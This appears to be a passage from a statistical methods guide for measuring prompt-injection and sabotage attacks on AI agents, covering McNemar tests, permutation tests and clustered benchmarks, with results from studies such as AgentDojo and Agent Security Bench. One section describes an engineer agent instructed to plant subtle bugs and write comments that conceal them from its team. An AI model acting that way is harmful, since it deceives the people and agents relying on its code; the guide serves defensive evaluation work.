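Only one of the 43 attacks in Shaw's suite worked on the undefended frontier model, so a perfect defence would have produced one discordant pair and a p-value of 1.

### What the concordant pairs are for

The test uses only the 18 of 100 tasks on which the two runs disagree. Some tasks are so easy that the agent completes them with or without the attack, and others are so hard that it always fails, so these pairs agree even if the attack does a good deal of harm on other tasks. Kartsonaki and Cox conclude that discarding the concordant pairs seems inevitable if the analysis is to allow for any number of very easy and very hard tasks. They also report that statisticians have often felt uneasy about doing so, because a large number of concordant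 pairs looks like evidence that the two conditions are equivalent.

Kübler and colleagues show that nothing is lost for the purpose of detection. The chance of finding an effect in a large sample depends on the ratio

√(number of tasks / share of discordant pairs) × difference in completion.

For all 100 tasks, the ratio is √(100/0.18) × 0.10 = 2.36. For the 18 discordant tasks alone, the difference rises to 10/18 and the ratio is √(18/1) × 10/18, which is also 2.36. They therefore recommend removing examples that are unlikely to change, and tested a way to cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the examples that do change.

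An evaluator who follows this advice should choose the tasks before seeing the main results, and should not present the difference on the remaining tasks as the effect on the whole benchmark. The size of the effect depends on the concordant pairs. If the evaluator adds 900 trivial tasks that the agent completes in both arms, b and c stay at 14 and 4 and the p-value stays at 0.031, but the drop in completion shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1.

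### How large the effect is

The difference between the arms and its standard error, with N for the number of pairs, are

difference = (b − c) / N

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.

In the example, the difference is 10 points and the standard error is √17/100, or 4.1 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 2 to 18 points. The attack probably does some harm, but we can't tell from these data whether it makes the agent fail one more task in fifty or almost one more in five.

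This simple interval can fail in small or lopsided samples. If the clean run alone succeeds in nine of ten pairs and the two runs agree in the tenth, the interval's upper limit is a drop of 109 percentage points. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, criticizes the older methods for faults of this kind. A score interval of Newcombe's type runs from 1.6 to 18.4 points in the 100-task example, so the choice of interval hardly matters there. The prompt-injection study *ASPI* uses a paired bootstrap. Its program repeatedly draws matched examples from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference each time. The spread of the results gives the interval, which the study reports next to an exact McNemar p-value.

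Another measure of the effect is the ratio b/c = 14/4 = 3.5, which statisticians call the conditional odds ratio. Odds are the probability of completing a task divided by the probability of failing it. In the model that Kartsonaki and Cox analyze, tasks can differ in difficulty to any extent, but the attack divides the odds by the same factor on every task, and b/c estimates that factor. Dividing the odds by 3.5 lowers a completion probability of 95% to 84%, 80% to 53%, and 50% to 22%. With only 18 discordant pairs, the estimate is very uncertain, and an exact 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 14.6.

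The odds ratio calculated from the table's totals, (80/20)/(70/30), is only 1.7. Both 3.5 and 1.7 are correct, but 3.5 applies to the odds on a single task, while 1.7 compares completion rates averaged over tasks of all difficulties. Papers should specify which odds ratio they report.

Another weakness of the conditional odds ratio is that it can change when the two arms share seeds. In the earlier one-token example, the attack lowered success from 60% to 50%. With independent draws, 30% of pairs were clean-only successes and 20% were attacked-only successes, which gives a ratio of 1.5, the true odds ratio. With a shared draw, the percentages were 10% and 0%, so the ratio is infinite. The difference in success rates was 10 points in both cases, which makes it the better main result to report. It is also easier to interpret.

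### Four versions of the p-value

Software offers several versions of McNemar's test, and they can disagree. All of them use only b and c.

| Version | Calculation | p-value for 14 and 4 | Fewest discordant pairs, all one way, for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | twice the binomial probability of a split at least this uneven | 0.031 | 6 |
| Mid-p | exact p-value minus the probability of the observed split | 0.019 | 5 |
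| Chi-square | normal approximation with z = (b − c)/√(b + c) | 0.018 | 4 |
| Continuity-corrected | the same, with the gap between b and c reduced by 1 | 0.034 | 6 |

The z in the chi-square version is the distance of b from its expected value, (b + c)/2, divided by the standard deviation of b, √(b + c)/2. In the example, z is 10/√18 = 2.36. Programs usually print its square, 5.56, and compare that with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The correction reduces z to 9/√18 = 2.12. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of exactly 14 heads in 18 tosses, 0.012, from 0.031, which gives 0.019. If b and c are equal, the mid-p value is 1 minus half the probability of the observed split.

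The exact test is conservative because b can only be a whole number. With 22 discordant pairs, a 17–5 split has an exact p-value of 0.017 and a 16–6 split has one of 0.052, with no possible value in between. An evaluator who rejects the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05 will therefore do so in only 1.7% of such experiments when the attack has no effect. The mid-p value of a 16–6 split is 0.035, so the mid-p test also rejects the null hypothesis for that split, and its false alarm rate with 22 discordant pairs is 5.2%. Its rate is lower for many other numbers of discordant pairs, and that number varies between experiments, so the overall rate can still be below 5%.

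To see whether it does, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculated the false alarm rate in 9,595 settings with 10 to 100 pairs by listing every possible outcome instead of simulating. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) simulated larger experiments of 500 pairs, with 1,500 trials in each of five settings. It used effects that the test should detect 80% of the time according to the large-sample formula.

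| Version | Average false alarm rate, 10–100 pairs | Highest false alarm rate, 10–100 pairs | Pairs for 80% power to detect a 25-point difference | Median power, 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.67% | 49 | 76% |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 43 | 79% |
| Chi-square | 4.3% | 5.37% | 42 | 79% |
| Continuity-corrected | 1.9% | 3.57% | 50 | 76% |

The first three columns of figures come from Fagerland and colleagues, and the last from Kotawala. The average false alarm rates look especially low because many of the 9,595 settings had success rates near 0 or 1, where discordant pairs are rare. The numbers of pairs are averages over several settings and are meant for comparing the versions, not for planning an experiment. A later section gives the formulas for planning.

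The mid-p test's type I error rate never exceeded 5% in any setting, although no theorem guarantees this. The chi-square test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the settings, by at most 0.37 percentage points. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test, accept the chi-square test if small violations are tolerable, and advise against the exact and corrected versions "in any situation". They also examined an exact test that uses the concordant pairs. It performed about as well as the mid-p test but is much harder to compute.

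Kotawala's results suggest that the choice matters less in larger experiments. With 500 pairs, every version had a false alarm rate within 1.1 points of 5%, and the exact test typically lost about three points of power. In the least favourable setting, though, its power fell 10 points short of the 80% target, compared with 6 points for the mid-p test.

Kartsonaki and Cox question the standard by which Fagerland and colleagues judge the tests. They argue that whether a test rejects exactly 5% of true null hypotheses matters for repeated decisions, such as routine screening, but not when the p-value expresses the strength of evidence. This distinction makes sense for attack experiments too. In a single study that reports b, c and an interval, the exact test is easy to defend, and readers can compute any other version themselves. If a company runs the same attack suite after every model update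 and investigates whenever p falls below 0.05, the exact test will miss real effects that the mid-p test would find. In both cases, the evaluator should choose the version before seeing the data.

Even with large samples, the versions of the test can give p-values on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. Kotawala compared two language models on 10,042 questions from the HellaSwag benchmark. The first model alone was right on 295 questions and the second alone on 249, a difference in accuracy of 0.46 percentage points. The evidence for a difference was equally weak under every version, but the p-value was 0.049 with the chi-square and mid-p versions and 0.054 with the exact version.

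A common rule of thumb is to use the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the chi-square approximation for 25 or more. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), a study of tools that detect AI-written text, switches to the continuity-corrected version of the approximation. That version closely approximates the exact test, so the switch causes no visible jump in the p-value, but switching to the uncorrected version does. With 17 clean-only pairs and 7 attacked-only pairs, the exact p-value is 0.064. Adding one clean-only pair brings the total to 25, and the uncorrected chi-square test then gives 0.028, while the exact test would give 0.043. The change of formula accounts for about two fifths of the drop from 0.064 to 0.028. Computers can easily run the exact test on counts of this size, so the evaluator can use the exact or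 mid-p version throughout.

### Where the coin-toss argument fails

The binomial formula requires the pairs to be independent. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), a study of attacks that mislead agents with true statements, states this condition for its own exact tests. The two runs within a pair can be dependent, and they are usually closely related because they share a task. But if an evaluator copied every pair in the 100-task example, b and c would become 28 and 8, and the chi-square p-value would fall from 0.018 to 0.0009 without any new information. Ten near-identical tasks built from one template cause a milder version of this problem, which the section on clusters covers.

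The argument also fails if the evaluator selects tasks by their clean outcome. Suppose the agent completes each task 90% of the time, the attack does nothing, and the evaluator keeps 100 tasks, all of which the clean run completed. About ten attacked runs will fail by chance, and no pair can have a failed clean run and a completed attacked run. With ten failures, McNemar's test would give p = 0.002. The evaluator can avoid this problem by rerunning the clean arm on the selected tasks and using the new runs in the pairs.

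A related problem arises in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, in an experiment on debates between agents that fixed in advance how many answers started out right and how many started out wrong. If twice as many start out right, chance alone will produce more changes from right to wrong than the reverse, so the test can't assume that both directions are equally likely. The paper instead uses Fisher's exact test, which is designed for two separate groups, to compare the share of initially right answers that changed with the share of initially wrong answers that changed.

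### Malicious agents in a coding workflow

*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* applies McNemar's test to an attack on teams of cooperating agents. Each team has a product manager, an architect, a project manager and an engineer, who work in sequence on a short Python problem. One language model plays all the roles. In the clean arm, the engineer has an ordinary job description. In the attacked arm, the description contains instructions to plant subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step too early, and to write comments that hide them. The other agents aren't told about this. Each team attempts the 164 problems of the HumanEval benchmark, and a problem counts as solved if the final code passes the benchmark's tests.

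The researchers tested ten models, five sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with up to 27 billion parameters. They had the models always choose the most probable token, so that each problem would need only one run per arm. In the basic workflow, a quality-assurance agent reviews the code, but nobody acts on the review. In the extended workflow, another agent, the Fixer, revises the code if the quality-assurance agent reports a problem.

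The table gives the results for the larger models under simplified prompts, which force the engineer's reply to begin with a phrase introducing the code. The split lists the number of problems only the clean team solved, then the number only the attacked team solved.

| Model | Split without Fixer | Drop in points | p-value | Split with Fixer | Drop in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
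| Gemma 3 4B | 14–1 | 7.9 | 0.001 | 6–0 | 3.7 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48–3 | 27.4 | < 10^−9 | 11–3 | 4.9 | 0.057 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42–3 | 23.8 | < 10^−8 | 6–2 | 2.4 | 0.289 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 4–0 | 2.4 | 0.125 | 0–0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 34–0 | 20.7 | < 10^−8 | 1–0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 88–0 | 53.7 | < 10^−15 | 1–0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Without the Fixer, the attack does far more damage with large models than with small ones. The researchers attribute this to skill at following instructions, since a model that can write correct code can also write code with one well-hidden bug. The smallest Qwen model solved 23% of the problems in both arms, with no discordant pairs. The p-value is 1 by convention, but this doesn't prove that the attack is harmless on other problems of the same kind. When an event occurs in none of n independent cases, its true rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence.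 Here the bound is 3/164, so the attack could still change the solve rate by up to about 1.8 percentage points.

With the Fixer, none of the differences was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They conclude that the Fixer restores the team to the level of the clean arm. The evidence is strong for the largest Qwen model, because a drop of 53.7 points shrank to a single problem. It is weaker for Gemma 3 12B. The remaining drop of 4.9 points has an interval from about 0.5 to 9.3, so it could be substantial, and the mid-p value of the 11–3 split is 0.035. Under simplified prompts, there were 27 problems across all ten models that the clean team solved but the attacked team with the Fixer did not. In 19 of these, the model had at least 9 billion parameters. The reviewer missed the bug in seven of the 19, the Fixer failed to repair it in eleven, and the program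 misread the reviewer's verdict in one.

The researchers corrected for multiple tests with Holm's method, ten p-values at a time. It compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on until one exceeds its limit. The choice of McNemar variant can decide whether a result is significant. The researchers used the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and the uncorrected chi-square version otherwise. Under the second prompting style, which kept the original software's longer role descriptions, Qwen 3.5 4B without the Fixer had a 24–9 split of discordant pairs. Its chi-square p-value of 0.009 is the sixth smallest of the ten and passes the limit of 0.010 at that rank, but the exact p-value of 0.014 would not.

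Those longer descriptions also produced the case, mentioned earlier, in which the attack appeared to help. Without the Fixer, the Gemma 3 4B team solved 50 problems in the clean arm and 66 in the attacked arm:

| | Attacked team solves | Attacked team fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clean team solves | 34 | 16 |
| Clean team fails | 32 | 82 |

The gain is 9.8 percentage points, with an interval from about 1.6 to 17.9. The published p-value of 0.021 comes from the chi-square version of the test, used because there are 48 discordant pairs. The exact p-value is about 0.029. Both are above Holm's limit of 0.0125 for the seventh smallest p-value.

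Chance could explain this result, but so could a difference between the prompts. In the clean arm, the engineer's description gave it a name and a set of professional goals, and the transcripts show that the small model sometimes stayed in character instead of programming. On one problem it wrote a task list with time estimates, thousands of characters long, and no code. The malicious description included an instruction to write only the function code, which may have kept the model on the task. Under simplified prompts, where both arms got that instruction and the forced opening, the clean team solved 63% of the problems and the attack reduced this to 55%.

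The two arms in the first comparison therefore differed in more than the instruction to plant bugs. McNemar's test can show that the discordant pairs lean to one side, but any difference between the two descriptions could be the reason. To measure the effect of sabotage alone, the clean arm would need the malicious description without the instructions about bugs, so that both engineers were told to write only code.

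## Permutation tests for repeated runs and graded scores

McNemar's test takes one yes-or-no outcome from each arm, but many attack experiments produce more than that. An evaluator may run each task five times per arm to separate the attack's effect from the rerun floor, or score each run by the number of checks it passes, as Zou and colleagues do in their memory experiments. Reducing these results to one yes or no per arm discards information. A permutation test uses all the data and doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve.

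The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the idea in 1935 with an experiment on tea, retold in *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024). A colleague claims to be able to tell whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. Fisher prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and serves them in random order. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so a colleague who is only guessing has a 1/70 chance of sorting them all correctly, and the p-value of a perfect score is therefore 1/70, or about 0.014.

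In an attack experiment, the runs take the place of the cups:

1. Choose a statistic that measures the effect, such as the sum over all tasks of the clean score minus the attacked score.
2. List every way in which the labels "attacked" and "clean" could have fallen under the design.
3. Recompute the statistic for each of these relabellings, leaving the scores themselves alone.
4. Count the relabellings, including the actual one, that put the statistic at least as far from zero as the observed value.

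The p-value is this count divided by the number of relabellings.

### Six tasks by hand

Suppose a scorer applies five checks to each run, and an evaluator runs six tasks once per arm.

| Task | Checks passed, clean | Checks passed, attacked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The differences add up to 11. Swapping the two labels of a task reverses the sign of its difference, so six tasks have 2^6 = 64 sign patterns. If all six signs are positive, the sum is 13, the largest possible. Making a difference of size d negative lowers the sum by 2d. The sum therefore reaches 11 or more only if no sign is negative, or if the only negative one belongs to one of the two differences of size 1. That makes three patterns, and their mirror images reach −11 or less, so

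p = 6/64 = 0.094.

The sizes of the differences matter here. A test that uses only their direction, five drops and one rise, gives a p-value of 14/64, or 0.22. The paired t-test, one of the methods Kotawala names for graded scores, gives 0.048, but it assumes normally distributed differences, and six tasks are too few to check that. With these numbers, the sign-flip test cannot give a p-value between 2/64 and 6/64, so its result falls below 0.05 only if all six differences have the same sign.

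The same test yields a confidence interval if we assume that the attack has the same effect on every task. The evaluator subtracts a hypothetical effect from every difference, repeats the test, and keeps each hypothetical effect that the test doesn't reject. In this example, the test rejects an effect only if subtracting it leaves all six differences on one side of zero, so the interval runs from −1 to 4 checks.

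### McNemar's test as a special case

With one yes-or-no outcome per arm, every difference is 1, −1 or 0. The previous section's 100-task example has 14 differences of 1, 4 of −1 and 82 of 0. Flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing, and flipping the signs of the other 18 at random is equivalent to tossing 18 coins. The exact McNemar test uses the same calculation, so the p-value is again 0.031.

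*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for comparing model evaluations that offers both the sign-flip test and McNemar's test. Its sign-flip test lists all sign patterns for up to 12 tasks and samples them at random for more, while its McNemar test switches to the continuity-corrected approximation when there are many discordant pairs. The two p-values it prints for a large yes-or-no dataset can therefore differ slightly, although the exact versions of the tests are identical.

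### Which labels may move

With five runs per arm, an evaluator can relabel a task in two natural ways. One is to average each arm's five scores, take the difference, and flip its sign, which is equivalent to swapping all five attacked runs with all five clean ones. The other is to shuffle the ten labels within the task, which gives 252 possible assignments.

Suppose there are only two tasks, each with five clean and five attacked runs, and every clean run succeeds while every attacked run fails. Flipping the sign of each task's difference gives four patterns, two of which are as extreme as the data, so p = 0.5. Shuffling the clean and attacked labels within each task gives 252², or 63,504, relabellings, and again two are as extreme, so p = 0.00003. Both p-values are correct because the tests are for different questions. The runs are very strong evidence that the attack breaks these two tasks,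 but two tasks are too few to show much about others like them.

A permutation test should relabel runs only in ways the experiment's design allows. When treatments are assigned separately within groups, as in experiments that Ritzwoller and colleagues describe, labels may move only within a group. Letting labels move between tasks adds differences in task difficulty to the chance variation, and pairing is meant to keep those differences out. If each attacked run shares an environment seed with one particular clean run, labels may swap only within those pairs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models' internal activity, flips signs where its measurements come in natural pairs and shuffles labels where they don't, because an invented pairing would reduce the test's power.

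### Too many patterns to list

A hundred tasks have about 10^30 sign patterns, but if the scores are whole numbers, a program can still find the exact p-value because many patterns have the same sum. The 64 patterns in the six-task example produce only 14 different sums. Fractional scores, such as 2/3 of the checks, become whole numbers when multiplied by a common denominator. The algorithm in *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) starts with a sum of zero and adds one task at a time. For each task, it moves half of every current sum's probability up by that task's difference and the other half down. A version that combines the tasks faster handled 10,000 sentences in about a tenth of a second, ten times as fast as sampling 20,000 random patterns.

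For other statistics, the evaluator draws relabellings at random and computes

p = (1 + number at least as extreme) / (1 + number drawn).

The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the actual labelling. If the attack does nothing, the actual labelling is one more random draw, so with m others it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that leaving out the ones causes too many false alarms. With 20 draws, the plain fraction is 0.05 or less whenever at most one draw is at least as extreme as the data. This has a probability of 2/21, so the false alarm rate is 9.5% instead of 5%. With 1,000 draws the rate is 5.1%, which does little harm in a single test.

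The plain fraction does harm when many tests are run. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a laboratory tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 draws each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 p-values come out as exactly zero, and they stay zero under any correction for multiple testing. A security team that tests 200 combinations of attack and model with 100 draws each would get about two zeros if no attack had any effect. The sampling program that Zmigrod and colleagues print uses the plain fraction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* adds one to the numerator and denominator, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/10,001.

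*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if the drawn relabellings all differ from each other and from the actual one. Most programs allow repeats, which makes the formula's p-values slightly too large. In one of Phipson and Smyth's cases, with two groups of five and 100 draws, the formula gives 0.0099 and the exact value is 0.0080. The test remains valid with few draws but has less power. With 10,000 draws, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002, so a borderline result can cross 0.05 when the test is rerun with a different seed. The evaluator should record that seed, which is unrelated to the model's sampling.

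### What makes the test exact

If, under the null hypothesis, every allowed relabelling was as likely to occur as the actual one, the observed statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the recomputed values. It therefore lands in the most extreme 5% at most 5% of the time. Ritzwoller and colleagues prove this for any statistic, number of tasks and distribution of scores. The evaluator has to choose the statistic in advance, because trying several and reporting the smallest p-value raises the false alarm rate.

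When a coin toss decides which run of each pair gets the attack, the relabellings are equally likely by construction. Wu and Ding (2018), in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*, base their theory on the random assignment alone and treat each unit's possible outcomes as fixed numbers.

Without a coin toss, the evaluator has to assume exchangeability, which means that swapping the labels would not change the probability of any set of results. This is reasonable if both runs use the same deterministic server. It fails if the provider updated the model between the clean runs and the attacked ones, because either the update or the attack could then explain a small p-value. If results are correlated across tasks, the evaluator may also have to flip the signs of whole groups of tasks together, as the next section explains.

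### No effect on any task, or no average effect

The strong, or sharp, null hypothesis is that the attack changes nothing on any task. The weak null is that its effects average to zero. Wu and Ding explain why permutation tests suit the strong null. If the attack changes nothing, an attacked run would have had the same score without the attack, so the result of every relabelling is known. The weak null does not determine what an attacked run would have scored without the attack.

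Evaluators usually care about the average effect, and the strong null is rarely plausible for injected text, since even harmless rewording changes some outcomes. But a test that is exact for the strong null can mislead evaluators about the average. Suppose an injected text helps the agent pass one more check on 90% of tasks and makes it fail nine more on the other 10%. The average effect is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. With probability 0.9^6, or 53%, a sample of six tasks includes only tasks where the text helps. All six differences are then +1, and p = 0.031. So in more than half of such experiments, the evaluator would report that the text helps on average. The test correctly rejects the strong null, because the text changes the score on every task, but the claim about the average is false.

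As a test of the average difference, the sign-flip test is exact only if the differences are spread symmetrically around zero. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the false alarm rate approaches 5% as the number of tasks grows, even without this symmetry. For claims about a fixed set of tasks, the test is too cautious, because it counts task-to-task variation in the attack's effect as noise.

Shuffling labels within tasks can falsely indicate an average effect when an attack lowers scores on some tasks and raises them on others. Suppose an attack lowers completion from 75% to 25% on half of all tasks and raises it from 25% to 75% on the other half. An evaluator draws 20 tasks and runs each ten times with the attack and ten times without it. The average difference varies between such experiments with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, mainly because a sample may contain more tasks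 of one type than of the other. The shuffles reproduce only the variation between runs, which gives a standard deviation of 5 points. The test would therefore indicate an average effect in about 41% of experiments, although the average over all such tasks is zero. Flipping the signs of the task averages would do so in about 5%.

Unequal variances cause a related error when the arms are independent groups. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, show that shuffling labels gives the wrong spread if the arms differ in both variance and size. Imagine 180 clean and 20 attacked runs of one task, scored from 0 to 100. Both arms average 60, but the standard deviation is 10 for clean runs and 30 for attacked ones. The variance of the difference between the averages is

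true variance = 30²/20 + 10²/180 = 45.6

variance under shuffling = 30²/180 + 10²/20 = 10.

Shuffling in effect exchanges the two sample sizes. The shuffled differences then have a standard deviation of 3.2 points when the real one is 6.7, so the test falsely detects a difference in about 36% of experiments. Half of these false alarms show an increase and half show a decrease. If the attack lowered the average slightly, the evaluator would therefore still report an increase in nearly 18% of experiments. With more attacked runs than clean ones, the shuffled standard deviation would be too large, and the test would miss real effects. Equal numbers of runs per arm prevent the problem in large samples. It also doesn't arise for yes-or-no outcomes on a single task, because two arms with the same completion rate have the same variance.

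The general remedy is a studentized statistic, which divides the difference by an estimate of its standard error:

t = (clean average − attacked average) / √(s_clean²/n_clean + s_attacked²/n_attacked),

where s is the standard deviation of an arm's scores and n its number of runs. The program recomputes both the numerator and the denominator in every shuffle. Chung and Romano prove that the test stays exact when the two arms have the same distribution and has the right false alarm rate in large samples when only their averages are equal. Ritzwoller and colleagues tried this on samples of 100 people from a survey of earnings, after shifting the data so that men and women had the same average. The plain test rejected too often, and more so when they widened the gap in variance, while the studentized test stayed close to 5%.

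For shuffles within tasks, the appropriate denominator is the standard error of the task differences, which would fix the 41% example. For sign flips with one difference per task, studentizing doesn't change the p-value, because flipping signs leaves the squared differences unchanged and the sign patterns therefore rank in the same order with or without it.

### Repeated runs on Agent Security Bench

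Bounite and Iklassov used permutation tests to measure small effects of defences on Agent Security Bench. The order in which this benchmark lists an agent's tools affects whether attacks succeed, so they shuffled the tools in each case using a recorded random key. Each label applies to a whole run of 400 cases under one key. The tests therefore don't assume that the cases are independent, but the conclusions cover only these 400 cases.

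The experiments compared defended and undefended agents in two ways. With separate keys, each run has its own key, and the test reassigns the labels across all the runs. With matched keys, both arms use the same keys, so each case has the same tool order in both, and the test flips the signs of the differences in attack success rate. The number of runs limits how small the p-value can be.

| Runs per arm | Smallest p-value, separate keys | Smallest p-value, matched keys |
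|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2/70 = 0.029 | 2/16 = 0.125 |
| 6 | 2/924 = 0.0022 | 2/64 = 0.031 |
| 8 | 2/12,870 = 0.00016 | 2/256 = 0.0078 |

Bounite and Iklassov began with four runs per arm and separate keys. They were making six comparisons, so Holm's correction required the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0083, and four runs per arm cannot produce a p-value that low. To make a significant result possible, they extended all the comparisons to six runs, regardless of the first results, and later used eight matched keys. The next table shows the change in attack success rate in percentage points, with Holm-corrected p-values.

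| Defence and agent | Separate keys, 6 runs per arm | p | Matched keys, 8 runs per arm | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning around the task, Llama 3.1 8B | −25.0 | 0.013 | −26.3 | 0.047 |
| Warning around the task, Qwen3.5-9B | −9.1 | 0.013 | −9.7 | 0.047 |
| Warning around the task, Mistral Nemo 12B | −27.1 | 0.013 | −27.3 | 0.047 |
| Task repeated after each tool output, Llama 3.1 8B | −3.2 | 0.013 | −4.6 | 0.047 |
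| Task repeated after each tool output, Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 | 0.013 | +0.4 | 0.250 |
| Task repeated after each tool output, Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.0 | 1.000 | −0.1 | 0.625 |

The warning clearly lowers attack success, though partly by stopping the agents from working. The share of cases where an agent called any tool fell by 20 to 52 percentage points.

The sandwich defence, which repeats the task, shows why matched keys are better for measuring small effects. With separate keys, the defence appeared to make Qwen3.5-9B significantly more vulnerable, by 1.2 points. But the undefended agent's attack success rate was also about 0.8 points higher under the defended arm's six keys than under the other six. On Llama 3.1 8B, a similar chance difference of 1.6 points between the sets of keys hid part of the defence's benefit. Matched keys remove this difference because both arms get the same tool orders.

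The results in the table are exploratory because the researchers had extended the design after seeing earlier results. They therefore specified a final test before running it, with eight fresh keys in both arms and two comparisons. Repeating the task lowered the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B under all eight keys, by 3.5 to 6.0 points and 4.8 on average. Only 2 of the 256 sign patterns are that extreme, so p is 0.0078, or 0.016 after correction for two comparisons. Inverting the test, as in the six-task example, gives a 95% interval of about 4.1 to 5.5 points. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average change was +0.3 points with a p-value of 0.125, so the apparent harm did not reappear.

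The sign-flip test checks whether the average effect across random tool orders is zero. This assumes that the differences are independent and would be symmetric around zero if the average effect were zero. The strong null, that the defence changed nothing, can be refuted by a single nonzero difference, because the server was deterministic and the keys matched, so all eight differences would have been exactly zero under that null.

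### How much the extra runs help

Bounite and Iklassov also tried the permutation test on the artificial defences they had used to measure how often McNemar's test misses a 3-point effect. In each of 2,000 trials per setting, they randomly split an agent's twelve runs into two arms of six and added the defence to every run in one arm. The permutation test used all twelve runs, while McNemar's test used one run per arm. The table shows how often each test reported an effect.

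| Agent | Test | No effect | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | permutation, 12 runs | 4.5% | 21.2% | 74.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | McNemar, 2 runs | 0.0% | 4.8% | 12.8% | 29.5% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | permutation, 12 runs | 3.0% | 63.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | McNemar, 2 runs | 0.0% | 4.4% | 24.4% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | permutation, 12 runs | 3.4% | 63.2% | 100% | 100% |
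| Qwen3.5-9B | McNemar, 2 runs | 5.4% | 15.4% | 39.4% | 74.9% |

The permutation test had six times as many runs, and this extra data accounts for most of the difference between 100% and 29.5%. By a rough calculation, a sign-flip test on the 400 case averages from the same twelve runs would detect the 3-point effect on Llama 3.1 8B nearly nine times in ten. The permutation test on whole runs does better still because it tests for an effect only on these 400 cases, so variation in the defence's effect from case to case doesn't reduce its power.

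With four runs per arm, the permutation test detected the 3-point effect on Llama 3.1 8B in only 65.0% of trials. With eight runs in total, the p-value can fall below 0.05 only if every run in one arm has a lower attack success rate than every run in the other.

A comparison with eight keys per arm takes 8 to 38 GPU-hours. The extra runs are hard to justify for the warning, since its effect on Mistral Nemo 12B was obvious from single runs. They are more useful for the sandwich defence on Llama 3.1 8B, where single runs had left it uncertain whether the defence worked at all.

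## Clusters and mixed-effects models

McNemar's test and the task-level sign-flip test both assume that pairs are independent. Many attack benchmarks break this assumption by design. In the first version of *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti and colleagues combined every user task with every attacker goal in the same suite:

| Suite | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attacked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
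| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

If the evaluator runs each user task once without an attack, that clean run is used in five to nine pairs, or 6.5 on average. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that the benchmark has since grown to over 900 combinations. However, combining tasks with more goals adds pairs without adding tasks.

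A cluster is a group of pairs whose outcomes tend to vary together. One cause is a shared clean run. Another is the task itself, since an agent that reads the poisoned file just before a payment may be vulnerable to every attack on that task. Pairs with the same attacker goal also form a cluster. Each goal appears in 16 to 40 cases, and if a model always refuses to send a security code, the attack fails in every case with that goal.

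### The design effect

A standard formula gives the cost of this dependence:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

effective number of pairs = number of pairs / design effect.

Here m is the number of pairs per cluster. The ICC, or intra-cluster correlation, is the correlation between the differences of two pairs from the same cluster. As the ICC rises from 0 to 1, the information in a cluster falls from that of m independent pairs to that of a single pair. With m = 6.5 and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 2.65, so the 629 cases carry as much information as about 237 independent ones. The standard error is √2.65, or about 1.6, times as large as the usual formula gives.

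An ICC of 0.3 is plausible. Suppose that all tasks are equally hard, the agent completes 80% of clean runs and 60% of attacked runs, and the runs are independent. The variance of the difference within a pair is then 0.40, with 0.16 from the clean run and 0.24 from the attacked run. If two pairs share a clean run, their differences have a correlation of 0.16/0.40 = 0.4, even though the tasks don't differ. With 97 tasks, the standard error of the average effect is 4.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for 629 independent pairs. Repeating the clean runs would reduce this error with the fewest extra runs. Four more per task, or 388 in all, would bring it down to 2.7 points.

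The ICC has to be that of the differences, not the raw outcomes. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) fitted a model of jailbreak success in which the variance was 2.32 between prompts and 0.36 between participants. On that model's scale, chance in a single outcome has a variance of 3.29, so the prompt accounts for about 39% of the total. Subtracting a clean run removes any part of the prompt's effect that is the same in both arms, so the ICC of the differences could be much lower.

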